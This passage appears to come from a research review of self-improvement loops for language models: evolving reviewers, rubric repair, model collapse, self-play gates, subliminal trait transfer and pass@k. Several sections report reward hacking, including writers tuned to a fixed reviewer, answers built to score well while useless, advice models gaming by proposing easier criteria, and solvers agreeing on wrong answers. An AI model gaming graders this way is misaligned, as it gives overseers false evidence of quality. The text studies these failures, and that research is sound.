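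An experiment with a fixed reviewer shows why the researchers wanted to replace the reviewer during the search. By the end, the fixed reviewer accepted all 75 of the writer's validation papers, although it judged only 78% of the human papers correctly. Its verdicts could no longer guide the search, whether the papers were good or had only come to suit that reviewer. When the researchers replaced the reviewer during the search, its accuracy on the human papers ended above 90%, and the writer's acceptance rate stayed near 90%.

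In the best-known result, a panel of four AI reviewers accepted 21.8% of the papers from a writer developed with a fixed evaluator and 40.5% of those from the new system's best writer. Finding the best writer took about five times as much search, but another writer from the same run reached 38.8% with nearly the same amount of search as the fixed-evaluator writer. One panel member was the system's own reviewer, but it doesn't account for the gain, since the rates without it were 25.7% and 43.7%.

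The panel's reviews still don't establish that the papers were better science. No human expert read the papers, and the reviewers disagreed widely, accepting between 5% and 86% of the best writer's papers.

The most lenient reviewer was also the most accurate on human papers, with 88% of its decisions correct, but it accepted AI-written papers at 1.4 to 1.9 times the rate of human ones. The labelled examples included no AI-written papers, so high accuracy on human papers did not guarantee sensible judgments of AI-written ones.

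To deal with this, Iacob and colleagues collected the AI-written papers that a replaced reviewer had accepted and rewarded later reviewers for rejecting them. Half of the replacement score depended on recognising good human papers, a quarter on recognising bad ones and a quarter on rejecting the collected papers. The resulting reviewer accepted 32% of human papers and about 30% of AI-written ones, but its accuracy on the human papers fell to 80%. Equal acceptance rates would be right only if the two groups of papers were equally good, and nobody checked whether they were.

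The programming results are easier to interpret because they are scored by running tests. The new system's coding agent solved 23 of 28 difficult tasks (82.1%) and the fixed-evaluator version solved 21 (75.0%), a difference that could easily be chance. On a larger set of 166 tasks, the new system's agent solved three more than the fixed-evaluator version.

### Recursive Reward Improvement

Recursive Reward Improvement, Dai and colleagues' method, is designed to find faults in a reward before training exposes them. In its test, described in the previous section, one model writes an answer meant to score well while being useless. If that answer scores too high, the system repairs the rubric before the trained model sees the task.

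The repair step proposes new criteria and keeps only those that separate the honest answer from the useless one. Criteria that add points must apply only to the honest answer, and criteria that deduct points must apply only to the useless one. The system then attacks the revised rubric again. In one medical task about an 82-year-old with an irregular heartbeat, the original rubric gave credit for using a stroke-risk score, even if the answer calculated it wrongly. After the repair added criteria for calculating the score correctly and justifying a drug's dose, the average reward on the task fell from 0.94 to 0.48.

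Repair reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it. In the main run with a 9-billion-weight model, the useless answer's average lead over the honest one fell from 0.43 to 0.01. The honest answer scored higher on a third of the repaired tasks, up from almost none, but only 22% of the repaired tasks reached the required margin of 0.20. Dai and colleagues keep the tasks that fell short because discarding them would remove nearly four-fifths of the repaired ones. When the system repaired a rubric during training and attacked it again, it found another exploit in 247 of 293 cases.

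Another model turned the exploits into advice for writing future rubrics. By the seventeenth version, the advice was to avoid words such as "mentions" and "discusses" and to require specific facts that a judge can check. This model could also exploit a loophole by recommending easier criteria, which raise the honest answer's score and so make a rubric look harder to exploit. The designers added a penalty for versions of the advice that raised honest scores above a fixed baseline, and the system reverted to the earlier text when a new version did worse.

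One experiment tested whether the method works without a stronger model to supervise it, using a frozen copy of the 9-billion-weight model in every role except that of the model in training. On the medical test, the trained model scored 0.521, compared with 0.418 after training on unrepaired rubrics. The frozen copy also graded the test, so the gain might have come from learning to write answers that this particular grader scores highly. A separate model, GPT-5.4, regraded the same answers and gave 0.475 and 0.352. These scores were lower but the gain was slightly larger, which is good evidence that the model had learned more than how to score well with the frozen copy.

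The rubrics improve during training, but only the model that answers the tasks has its weights changed. The judge that applies the rubrics, the attacker and the rubric writer all keep the same weights, and the limits on criteria and points are written in code. Medical reference works provide facts for the rubrics, and the physicians who wrote the test decided what counts as a good answer to it. The system also compares its tasks with the test's general features, such as the number of criteria per task.

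The outside references seem to matter. With retrieval turned off, the gain over unrepaired rubrics fell from 10.3 points to 4.0, or from 12.3 to 6.2 when GPT-5.4 did the grading. But the model in that experiment also had no search tools during the test, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of retrieval on the rubrics.

### When the model and its judge make the same mistakes

These systems are meant to improve in a loop, where a better model makes a better judge, which then trains a still better model. But if the model and the judge are prone to the same mistakes, the judge may score those mistakes as correct, and each round of training may make them more common.

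Adding evaluators helps only if they make different mistakes. The earlier evaluator accepted 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. On problems where 2% of attempts are correct, about 16% of the answers it accepts are correct. If a second evaluator is equally good and makes independent mistakes, about 62% of the answers that both accept are correct. If it makes exactly the same mistakes as the first, the figure stays at 16%. Two copies of one model are likely to be closer to this last case, even with different instructions.

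The mathematics experiments with the Red Queen Gödel Machine may be an example. Three graders marked proofs of 20 olympiad problems. All three gave full marks to 11 of the proofs from an older system designed by people. For the new system's best prover, two graders gave full marks to 8 and 9 proofs, but the grader that had developed alongside it gave full marks to 12. Excluding that grader's marks, the new prover was no better than the older system, averaging 4.03 out of 7 against 4.08.

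This may mean that the prover had learned to satisfy its own grader. But that grader was also the most accurate of the three on human-marked proofs, so it may have correctly accepted proofs that the others rejected. The study has no human marks for these proofs, so it can't show which explanation is right.

Recursive Reward Improvement has a similar limit. In one legal task, the "honest" answer and the exploit both relied on the same invented law, so comparing them could not reveal the mistake. In the runs on finance and legal tasks, the supposedly better answer was no better in 19% of reported exploits in the first half of training and 30% in the second. In the runs on scientific and consulting reports, the share of cases with a faulty answer key rose from 28% to 35%. An AI model classified the cases, so the exact shares are uncertain. Dai and colleagues conclude that, as training removes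 the easier flaws, those that remain are increasingly ones the loop can't verify itself.

The experiments show that a system can get better results by revising its reviewers or rubrics during training than by keeping the original ones, at least for a limited number of rounds and with outside information to correct it. The clearest evidence is the regrading by GPT-5.4, which used criteria written by physicians. None of the three projects ran a long loop without outside information and had people check the results, so the experiments don't show whether a judge can keep improving on its own.

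Anchoring an evaluator to a set of labels also limits how far it can improve. Iacob and colleagues point out that the evaluator can drift if the labels are weak or biased, and that even good labels, which keep it accurate, tie it to the decisions they record. For example, a reviewer chosen for its agreement with past conference decisions may learn to reject an original paper that the conferences would also have rejected.

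## When does training on its own output make a model worse?

When a model trains on its own output, rare answers can disappear by chance, and even a perfect evaluator can't reward an answer that the model no longer writes. Small errors can also build up from round to round. Researchers call the resulting loss of variety and accuracy *model collapse*.

### What happens to a bell curve

Suppose a model has only two parameters, the mean and variance of a normal distribution (a bell curve). We draw 100 points from a normal distribution with a variance of 1 and fit the model to them by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the parameter values that make the data most probable. We then draw 100 new points from the fitted curve, refit the model to those, and repeat.

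The maximum-likelihood estimate of the variance is the average squared distance from the sample mean. The points lie slightly closer to their own mean than to the true one, so the estimate is too low, averaging 1 − 1/100 = 0.99 times the true variance. The expected variance after *k* rounds is therefore 0.99^*k* times the original, or about 90% of it after 10 rounds and 37% after 100.

A typical run keeps less variance than this average, because a few runs in which the variance happens to grow pull the average up. After 100 rounds, half of all runs have less than about 13% of the original variance. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues prove in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (*Nature*, 2024) that the variance still shrinks to zero with probability 1 when each round uses unbiased estimates, so correcting the bias does not prevent collapse.

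Rare items disappear in a similar way. An item with a 1% probability has a 37% chance of being absent from a sample of 100, and a model that copies the sample's frequencies will then never produce it again. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) shows that an item with λ copies in the original data has at least a 1 − exp(−λ/*k*) chance of surviving *k* rounds. For an item with ten copies, the chance is at least 63% after 10 rounds and 10% after 100. Larger samples slow the loss. With 10,000 points per round instead of 100, the bell curve's expected variance would take about 10,000 rounds to fall to 37% of its original value.

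Shumailov and colleagues also tested a language model with 125 million weights. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia articles, used it to generate a dataset of the same size, trained the next model on that dataset, and continued for nine generations. They measured *perplexity*, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better. Fine-tuning on the real articles reduced perplexity from 115 to 34. When later generations were trained without real data, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. When they kept a random 10% of the real data in each generation, the damage was minor.

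The models also produced more and more text that was highly probable under the first model, along with some that the first model would never have produced. The researchers generated the text with beam search, which probably contributed to this because it looks for highly probable continuations and so leaves out unusual ones from the start.

### Keeping the original data

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that earlier researchers had mostly discarded the old data in each round, whereas on the internet new text is added to the old. They analysed linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship, and compared the effect of replacing the real data with synthetic data to the effect of accumulating synthetic data alongside it.

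If each round replaces the data, each adds a fresh error of the same size, and after *n* rounds the expected error is *n* times that of the first model. If the data accumulates, the batch from round *i* makes up only 1/*i* of the training set, so its contribution to the squared error shrinks to 1/*i*². The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. Growing the dataset without keeping the real data gives a result in between:

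| Rounds | Replace the data | Replace it with ever more synthetic data | Keep all the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |

Small language models, with 9 million to 125 million parameters, behaved much as the theory predicts. Their error on a set of children's stories rose when each round's output replaced the earlier data, and stayed level or fell when the output was added to it. The stories used as real data were written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. For image models, accumulating data greatly slowed the rise in error but did not stop it, and the generated faces lost details such as glasses.

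Even if the error stays bounded, it can be larger than it would be with real data alone. In the regression, a model that keeps all its earlier data ends up with 64% more error, and *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites other work that also finds an increase in error. The dispute is also partly about what "collapse" means. Shumailov and colleagues count the loss of rare cases as early collapse, whereas Gerstgrasser and colleagues, in their theory, use the term only for error that grows without limit. *Position* (2025), which argues that the public debate exaggerates the danger, found eight definitions in use, some of which are incompatible.

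### How much outside information is enough?

Accumulation limits the damage, but a self-improvement loop is supposed to improve the model. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026) argues that a loop with no lasting external signal, such as new human data, feedback from an environment or a fixed verifier, can't systematically increase a model's information about the world. Everything in that loop comes from the model and random numbers. A loop like R-Zero's, which trains on majority answers, can still help a model make better use of the information it already has.

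*When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) analyses networks of models that learn from one another. In its theory, even a model trained entirely on synthetic data avoids collapse if the model that generates the data learns only from stable sources.

For human data, the amount needed depends partly on how the model samples its output. Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Model Collapse*, study a loop that adds μ human examples for every synthetic one. The model's probabilities, θ, then change according to

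dθ/d*t* = τ(θ) − θ + μ(θ₀ − θ) + ε

where θ₀ is the human distribution and ε is the training error. The function τ represents *temperature*, a setting that makes likely outputs even likelier when it is below 1. At a temperature of exactly 1, τ(θ) equals θ, so the first two terms cancel and any steady supply of human data pulls the model back towards θ₀.

At lower temperatures, the human data has to counteract the sharpening. Suppose people give two answers equally often, but the model has drifted to 60% and 40%. At a temperature of 0.8, it would write them about 62% and 38% of the time, and training on that output would widen the gap. According to the equation, the model in this two-answer case stays balanced only if the human share of new data is above 1 minus the temperature, which is 20% here.

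Marchi and colleagues prove a condition that guarantees stability for any number of possible outputs. They argue that earlier estimates of how much human data is needed were too low, because those estimates used a measure of distance that shrinks as the number of outputs grows. But at a temperature of 1, if the rarest output has a probability of 1%, their own condition requires more than 20,000 human examples for each synthetic one. The equation itself shows that far fewer can be enough in that case, so the condition is not an estimate of how much human data developers need.

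A verifier can replace new human data, but the model then inherits the verifier's errors. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* for linear regression with a verifier that answers only yes or no. Suppose the true value is 10, the model's estimate is 12 and the verifier's estimate is 10.5. Repeated filtering moves the model towards 10.5, which cuts its error from 2 to 0.5. More rounds bring no further gain, and a model that started at 10.1 would get worse. A stricter verifier changes how fast the model converges, but the model still converges to 10.5.

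The improvement can be large when the verifier is good. Yi and colleagues trained an image generator on only 500 handwritten digits, and after 40 rounds of retraining on its own filtered output, its digits looked comparable to those of a generator trained on 60,000. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) cites experiments in which training on verified model output worked better than training on a full human-written dataset.

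The check also has to measure something relevant. Song, Cai and Zhao (2026), in *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, put four code models through five rounds of training on their own programs, with 5,000 programs per round. The fixed filters checked whether a program compiled, or whether it was long enough and not too repetitive. The self-filters kept the quarter of programs that the model itself rated highest. These are the percentages of problems solved on HumanEval+, a set of programming tasks, with the best filter of each kind:

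| Model | Before | No filter | Fixed filter | Self-filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder (1.1B) | 17.1 | 7.3 | 7.9 | 10.4 |
| StarCoder2 (3B) | 27.4 | 10.4 | 9.2 | 12.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder (1.5B) | 37.2 | 4.3 | 9.8 | 12.2 |
| Code Llama (7B) | 28.7 | 13.4 | 17.1 | 13.4 |

Every model got much worse with every filter. Song and colleagues prove that a self-filter has no effect once the model gives all its own code the same score, and conclude that stable training needs external verification. Their results support that conclusion only weakly, since the self-filter did best for three of the four models on this test. On a second test, two of the models did best with no filter.

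A more likely explanation is that none of the filters checked whether a program solved its task. With the compile check, 90% of the Qwen model's accepted programs ran, up from 33% without it, but a program can run and still do the wrong thing. ReST-EM, which kept only programs that passed tests, did improve in its first round.

### Self-play with and without a gate

When a model also writes its tasks, bad tasks can do as much harm as bad answers. Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) separated the two problems in *Survive or Collapse*, using a self-play loop similar to Absolute Zero's. Qwen3-4B-Base was both proposer and solver, and the solver tried 16 times to predict the printed output of each Python program.

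A *data gate* controlled which tasks could enter the training pool. With the gate on, a program had to run successfully and give the same output twice. With it off, any response in a readable format got in.

The researchers varied the solver's and proposer's rewards separately. A *grounded* solver earned 1 for matching the output of the Python interpreter. For an *intrinsic* solver, each answer earned the share of the 16 answers that agreed with it. If ten answers were "0" and six were "7", each "0" earned 10/16 and each "7" earned 6/16, regardless of which was correct. The proposer earned 1 minus the solver's success rate, which was measured against the interpreter's output for a grounded proposer and against the proposer's own claimed output for an intrinsic one.

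| Gate | Proposer | Solver | Accuracy on Python (0.14 at the start) | Accuracy on control task (about 0.53 at the start) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | grounded | grounded | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| On | grounded | intrinsic | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| On | intrinsic | intrinsic | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Off | grounded | grounded | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Off | intrinsic | grounded | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Off | grounded | intrinsic | 0.002 | 0.38 |
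| Off | intrinsic | intrinsic | 0.007 | 0.18 |

When a Python interpreter screened the practice tasks, a solver rewarded only for agreement learned nearly as much Python as one rewarded for correct answers. The screening still gave the agreement-rewarded solver outside information.

With the gate off, the intrinsic solver learned to give the same answer every time. Once all 16 answers agree, every advantage is zero, so training no longer corrects a shared mistake. Within about 200 steps, the solver's agreement reward exceeded its true accuracy by almost 1.0, the largest possible gap.

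The grounded solver failed for a different reason. Without a gate, the Python pool filled with programs whose output can change from run to run, for example because it depends on the order in which Python stores a set. The control task shows that these programs caused the failure. It used a small language with 15 operators, in which a valid program produces the same whole number every time it runs. On this task, the grounded solver stayed near its starting accuracy even without the gate, while the intrinsic solver still collapsed.

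Pu and colleagues conclude that no reward they tested is sufficient without a gate. This claim is too broad, because a grounded reward did prevent collapse in the control task, where every problem had a definite answer. However, the reward did not clearly produce any learning. With 150 test problems, the standard error is about four percentage points, so accuracies of 0.50 and 0.58 are both compatible with no change.

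#### Why a grounded proposer made things worse

Without the gate, the intrinsic solver collapsed sooner on Python when its proposer was grounded. Pu and colleagues call this the "Grounded Proposer Paradox". They suggest that a grounded proposer writes cleaner programs, which make the solver's answers more likely to agree, whether or not they are correct.

This explanation is uncertain because it rests on a comparison of two runs, and the gate also restricts training to clean programs without causing collapse. The rewards may be part of the reason. A grounded proposer is rewarded most when the solver is wrong, and an intrinsic solver is rewarded most when its answers agree, so together they favour tasks on which the solver's answers agree but are wrong.

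#### What a small leak did

The researchers then let a fraction of the rejected programs through the gate, using intrinsic rewards for both roles. A 5% leak from the start of training hardly changed test accuracy, which went from 0.674 to 0.668. But the gap between the solver's reward and its true accuracy on the training tasks grew from 0.16 to 0.44. Test accuracy was still 0.651 with a 20% leak but fell to 0.004 with a 40% leak.

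A developer who watched only the average over a broader set of tests would have missed this collapse on the task the model was practising. With a 40% leak, the average was 0.329, slightly above its starting value of 0.313, and it did not fall below that until the leak reached 70%.

A 5% leak introduced at step 150 did more damage than one present from the start. For 250 steps the model performed about as well as a fully gated run. By step 450 its accuracy had dropped to 0.420, compared with 0.674 for the gated run, and by step 500 it had recovered only to 0.481. There was only one run of this kind, so it is hard to know how much of the difference was due to chance.

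A strict gate on new tasks prevented collapse, but the model eventually stopped improving. Late in training, fewer than 1% of the proposer's tasks entered the pool, and the solver had already practised enough on the old ones. Pu and colleagues suggest occasionally adding outside tasks.

These results come from one model with 4 billion weights, runs of at most 700 steps, and tasks that a program can check by running them twice. Larger models may write fewer ambiguous programs, and many subjects have no equivalent of the gate. R-Zero also trains on agreement, and its filter does not check whether a question has a definite answer. These experiments give reason to doubt that its gains would continue indefinitely, but its training procedure is different, so it may fail later or in another way.

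### Collapse when the reward is correct

A model can get worse from training on its own output even when the evaluator is accurate. In the grounded runs without a gate, the interpreter recorded exactly what each program printed, yet the model lost nearly all its ability to predict output. If a program can print three words in any of six equally likely orders, even a perfect solver will match the recorded output only one time in six, so training reinforces lucky guesses.

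GRPO can also fail when correct rewards are rare, as it did without a KL penalty in the *Target Policy Optimization* experiments. Even when training goes well, it can do less obvious damage by leaving the model with fewer ways to solve the problem.

The policy gradient changes the proportions of equally good answers, which the earlier formula for the best policy preserves. Suppose a model can give correct answer A, correct answer B or a wrong answer, and training adjusts a separate score, or *logit*, for each. If the success rate is *p*, the expected gradient raises A's logit in proportion to π(A) · (1 − *p*) and B's in proportion to π(B) · (1 − *p*), so the more common correct answer gains faster.

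Suppose a model initially gives correct answer A 6% of the time and correct answer B 4% of the time, so A makes up 60% of its correct answers. A's share rises to about 82% when the model's success rate reaches 90%, and to about 92% when it reaches 99%. Filtering out wrong answers and fitting the rest exactly would have kept A's share at 60%. The numbers will differ in real networks, which share weights between answers and learn from small random samples, but variety can shrink even when the reward has no faults. A KL penalty counteracts this loss of variety.

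Lost variety matters most when a model's favoured method fails on a problem that an abandoned method would have solved. The next section covers an audit of problems that models became unable to solve during self-training.

### Traits that pass through a filter

Data can be correct, varied and relevant and still pass on an unwanted trait. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Cloud and colleagues told a teacher model to be obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a student model on the numbers alone. The student sometimes became obsessed with cats too, even answering questions with "Purrfect!" Cloud and colleagues called this effect *subliminal learning*.

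The training data never mentioned cats, so a filter that searched for the trait would have found nothing to remove. The effect was reliable in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and researchers have also found it in smaller Qwen and Gemma models.

The teacher and student normally need to share a base model. A short calculation suggests why. Suppose both start from the same weights and the teacher's then change by a small amount, Δ. Let *J* be the matrix of derivatives of the model's outputs on some text with respect to its weights. If training moves the student's outputs a small step towards the teacher's on that text, the student's weights change in the direction *J*ᵀ*J*Δ. The component of this change along Δ is proportional to ‖*J*Δ‖², which is never negative, so the student moves towards the teacher's weights, or at least not away from them, whatever the text is about. This isn't guaranteed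 if the student starts from different weights.

Self-improvement loops usually meet this condition. ReST-EM, for example, fine-tunes the original base model each round on the output of a model trained from the same base. Restarting from the base model might therefore not remove a trait the previous model picked up, even if every answer in the data was correct. The cat experiments don't show that this happens in such loops, where most of the data is solutions to problems and nobody has told the teacher to have a strange preference.

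The effect may also depend on the fine-tuning method. The 2026 paper attributes it to LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. OpenAI doesn't publish the details of its fine-tuning service, so outside researchers can't directly check this explanation on the models in which Cloud and colleagues found the effect most reliably.

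## Do these methods give a model new abilities or make its existing ones more reliable?

Reinforcement learning raised DeepSeek-R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME problems from 15.6% to 77.9%. The model may have learned to solve problems that its base model could not, or to solve reliably what the base model solved only occasionally. Accuracy on single attempts doesn't show which of these happened.

### Pass@k

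Researchers try to separate the two by giving each model many attempts. *Pass@k* is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, then

pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If a model solves a problem in 2% of attempts, its pass@1 is 2% and its pass@100 is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. Whether the model looks capable therefore depends on how many attempts it gets.

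To estimate pass@k, researchers generate *n* attempts, count the *c* correct ones, and work out what share of all possible groups of *k* attempts contains at least one of them:

1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*)/C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. With four attempts, one of them correct, three of the six possible pairs include the correct one, so pass@2 is 50%.

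Which of two models scores higher can depend on *k*, the number of attempts allowed per problem. Suppose a base model solves each of 100 problems 10% of the time, while a trained model always solves 80 of them and never solves the other 20. With one attempt, the trained model leads by 80% to 10%. With 100 attempts, the base model solves nearly all the problems, and the trained model still solves 80.

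### Base models that overtake their trained versions

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this crossing in many real models when they compared each one before and after reinforcement learning with an exact checker. For mathematics, they used models with 7 to 32 billion weights and allowed up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then moved ahead. On one test, the 32-billion-weight base model led by about nine percentage points with 128 attempts. The same pattern appeared in code and visual mathematics.

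The researchers also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves, on 2,000 competition problems, and tested it on 821 others. The figures are percentages of problems solved:

| Training steps | Training problems, 1 attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts | Test problems, 1 attempt | Test problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
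| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

On the test problems, the last 300 steps raised pass@1 by 3.2 points and lowered pass@256 by 4.4 points. Shorter runs did little harm. In a comparison of six update rules, pass@256 on the test problems ended between 67.0% and 69.7%, close to the base model's 69.1%.

Lucky guesses could inflate such scores. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would have a 64% chance of including the right one. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On school mathematics, the base model reached the correct answer through valid reasoning at least once for 24 of the 25 problems it had solved less than 5% of the time. On AIME, it did so for five of six problems. Guessing is less of a concern for code, because a program is unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

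The lost coverage was hard to restore. Sampling the trained model at a higher temperature, to make its answers as varied as the base model's, helped slightly, but coverage stayed below the base model's. Raising the number of attempts per training question from 8 to 32 also helped a little. Adding a weak KL penalty (β = 0.001), which should in theory preserve variety, left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much lower.

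*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a similar result on easier material. After training, a small Qwen model solved 29 school mathematics problems that it had previously got wrong. The base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts, and a single attempt succeeded 23.5% of the time on average. Much of the benefit of short training came from better answer formatting. Longer training also improved reasoning modestly.

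Distillation gave a different result. Yue and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions beat its base model at every *k* they tested. Training on those solutions gave the smaller model methods that DeepSeek-R1 already used.

### ProRL's gains and losses

In 2025 Liu, Diao and colleagues argued the opposite with ProRL, short for "prolonged reinforcement learning". They hold that the ceiling appears mainly in subjects the base model already knows well, and that long training can extend a model's reasoning in others. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, using a version of GRPO. They used a KL penalty and regular resets of the reference model, among other measures, to keep the model trying varied answers throughout a long run.

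Four of ProRL's authors then helped to examine it more closely. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, gave the models before and after training the same large number of attempts, at least 1,024 per question and up to 16,384 on some puzzles. They sorted 3,404 questions by which model had solved them at least once. For ProRL's second released version:

- both models solved 2,388
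- only the trained model solved 48
- only the base model solved 175
- neither solved 793.

Chance alone would produce about as many gains as losses. A split of 175 losses to 48 gains is far too uneven for that, so the net loss is real. It is less clear how many of the 48 gains are real, because the study didn't measure how many gains an untrained model would show by chance.

Results on individual puzzles show why single-attempt scores can mislead. On a hard graph-colouring task, ProRL's first version succeeded 96% of the time in one attempt, compared with 12% for the base model, but both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. On a task about counting animals' legs, ProRL scored 28% in one attempt and the base model 4%, but with 1,024 attempts the base model led by 40% to 30%. On three other kinds of puzzle, ProRL was still ahead at the largest number of attempts shown, which is the study's best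 support for the view that training added new abilities.

The AIME result is weaker evidence for a loss. With 8,192 attempts, the base model solved 28 of 30 problems and ProRL solved 25, but random guessing would very probably solve all 30 in that many tries. Wu and colleagues warn that even rare false acceptances can matter with so many attempts.

The other trained models in the study also lost more questions than they gained, though the two with 14 billion parameters could still solve about 99% of the questions their base models could.

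### A curriculum with some help from a teacher

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, a June 2026 study, tried to reach the problems that ordinary reinforcement learning misses because every attempt at them fails. The researchers' method has three stages, which they ran three times on each of five models:

1. The model attempts each training problem 256 times, which shows how hard the problem is for that model.
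2. A teacher model writes solutions to 20 to 43 problems that the model solves rarely or not at all, and the researchers fine-tune the model on them.
3. GRPO trains the model on a range of problems chosen to include some it can solve and some near or beyond its limit.

Average pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points over the base models on two years of AIME and a set of 500 competition problems. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points on average, but the results varied widely. One model's pass@256 on the 2025 AIME rose from 12.2% to 36.7%, while another's on the 500 competition problems fell from 73.6% to 55.4%. So the narrowing that Yue and colleagues found does not always happen.

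This is probably not a new ability that the model taught itself, since a teacher wrote 60 to 103 solutions for each model over the three rounds. The study also has no comparison with models that received the teacher's solutions but no reinforcement learning, so it can't show how much the solutions and the reinforcement learning each contributed.

Some base scores also look too low. A model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 solved only 15.2% of the 500 competition problems in one attempt, compared with 49.8% for an older general-purpose model of similar size. If many of its answers were cut off or badly formatted, training could raise the score by correcting this. Two of the paper's tables also give different one-attempt scores for the trained Qwen2.5-7B on those problems, 63.9% and 46.1%. The tables agree on the pass@256 scores, but the reported count of 226 newly solved problems is less certain,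 because the paper lists 86 problems as unsolved by one model before training, while the benchmark scores imply about 53.

### Why the results differ

The choice of tasks explains part of the disagreement. Most tests use mathematics and code, which are common in pretraining data, so base models can already solve many of the problems occasionally. Training can add more where the base model is weaker. Questions the base model had not solved made up 3.6% of those that ProRL's second version solved outside mathematics, and 0.7% of those it solved in mathematics.

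Training length alone does not explain it. Longer training narrowed coverage in Yue and colleagues' run, and Wu and colleagues saw the same in a 1.5-billion-weight model trained for 300 steps with DAPO. On a set of olympiad problems, the model's pass@256 fell from 88.0% to 79.7%. On two harder tests, it solved more problems partway through training than at the start, but fewer by the end. ProRL trained for longer but also changed several other things, which nobody has tested one at a time.

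Easier intermediate problems may matter more, because solving a long problem requires getting every step right. A model that gets each step right half the time solves a ten-step problem about once in 1,000 attempts. If practice on shorter problems raises its accuracy to 90% per step, it solves the ten-step problem 35% of the time. Its success rate on a 20-step problem rises from about one in a million to 12%. The base model would almost certainly fail the 20-step problem in several thousand attempts, so solving it after practice would look like a new ability even though the model could already do every step.

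One way to supply such steps is to start the model partway through a solution, so that it practises the last part before the whole problem. Cai and colleagues cite earlier work that does this. Their own curriculum includes a teacher's solutions in every round, so it doesn't isolate the effect of easier problems.

### Phantom gains

All these comparisons depend on measuring very low success rates, where chance has a large effect. *Phantom Gains* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, August 2026) measured that effect by repeatedly testing an untrained model as if it had been trained.

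Earlier work had counted a problem as newly solved if the base model failed every attempt and the trained model succeeded at least once. Xu and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B, without further training, 128 attempts at each of 60 AIME problems, then repeated the test. By that criterion, the unchanged model newly solved 7 of the 25 problems it had failed in the first test. It answered each of the seven correctly only once in 128 attempts. A problem with a true success rate of 0.5% has a 53% chance of yielding no correct answers in 128 attempts and a 47% chance of yielding at least one in the next 128.

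Requiring two correct answers instead of one removed all seven, but across 110 comparisons of the untrained model with itself, the stricter rule still counted 5.8% of unsolved problems as gains. Xu and colleagues therefore pooled 11 separate tests of the untrained model, which gave them 1,408 attempts per problem, and checked statistically whether each problem's success rate had risen after training. When they held out each of the 11 tests in turn and treated its results as a trained model's, the method found no gains.

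#### Distillation and self-training on equal terms

The researchers then compared several kinds of training on Qwen3-8B. Each lasted three rounds and used the same pool of problems, and the fine-tuning methods trained on similar numbers of solutions. Majority-vote training used the model's own solutions that agreed with its most common answer, STaR used those that matched the known answer, and distillation used a stronger model's correct solutions. A fourth method used policy-gradient training with the majority vote as the reward.

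| Training | Change in AIME accuracy (points) | Rarely solved problems that improved, out of 22 |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, three runs | +3.3, −1.5, +0.7 | 2, 1, 0 |
| STaR | +1.8 | 2 |
| Majority vote with policy gradient | +1.6 | 1 |
| Distillation, three runs | +13.0, +14.7, +15.8 | 10, 11, 8 |
| None | – | 0 |

The 22 problems are those that the untrained model solved at most five times in 1,408 attempts. Distillation improved results on many more of them. Its larger overall gain in accuracy did not explain the difference, because it helped disproportionately on these problems relative to easier ones.

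The untrained model never solved ten of the 22 problems. Distillation improved results on five of these in at least one run, and the self-training methods improved results on two between them, a difference that could be due to chance. So the experiment shows that a stronger teacher helped with problems the model rarely solved, but not that the teacher added solutions the model could never have found, or that self-training can't add such solutions.

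The policy-gradient result is less reliable than the others because all three runs of that method ended with the model repeating itself endlessly. In one run, the accuracy of the majority vote rose from 77.9% to 85.1% while this was happening, so a developer watching only the vote would have thought training was going well.

#### Problems lost while accuracy rose

To look for losses, Xu and colleagues used 1,163 other problems, chosen because the model's success rate on them was neither very high nor very low. They counted a problem as lost if the model had solved it at least half the time and its success rate later fell below about 41%. The model lost 106 problems after STaR and 88 after majority-vote training. An untrained model tested the same number of times typically appeared to lose 8.

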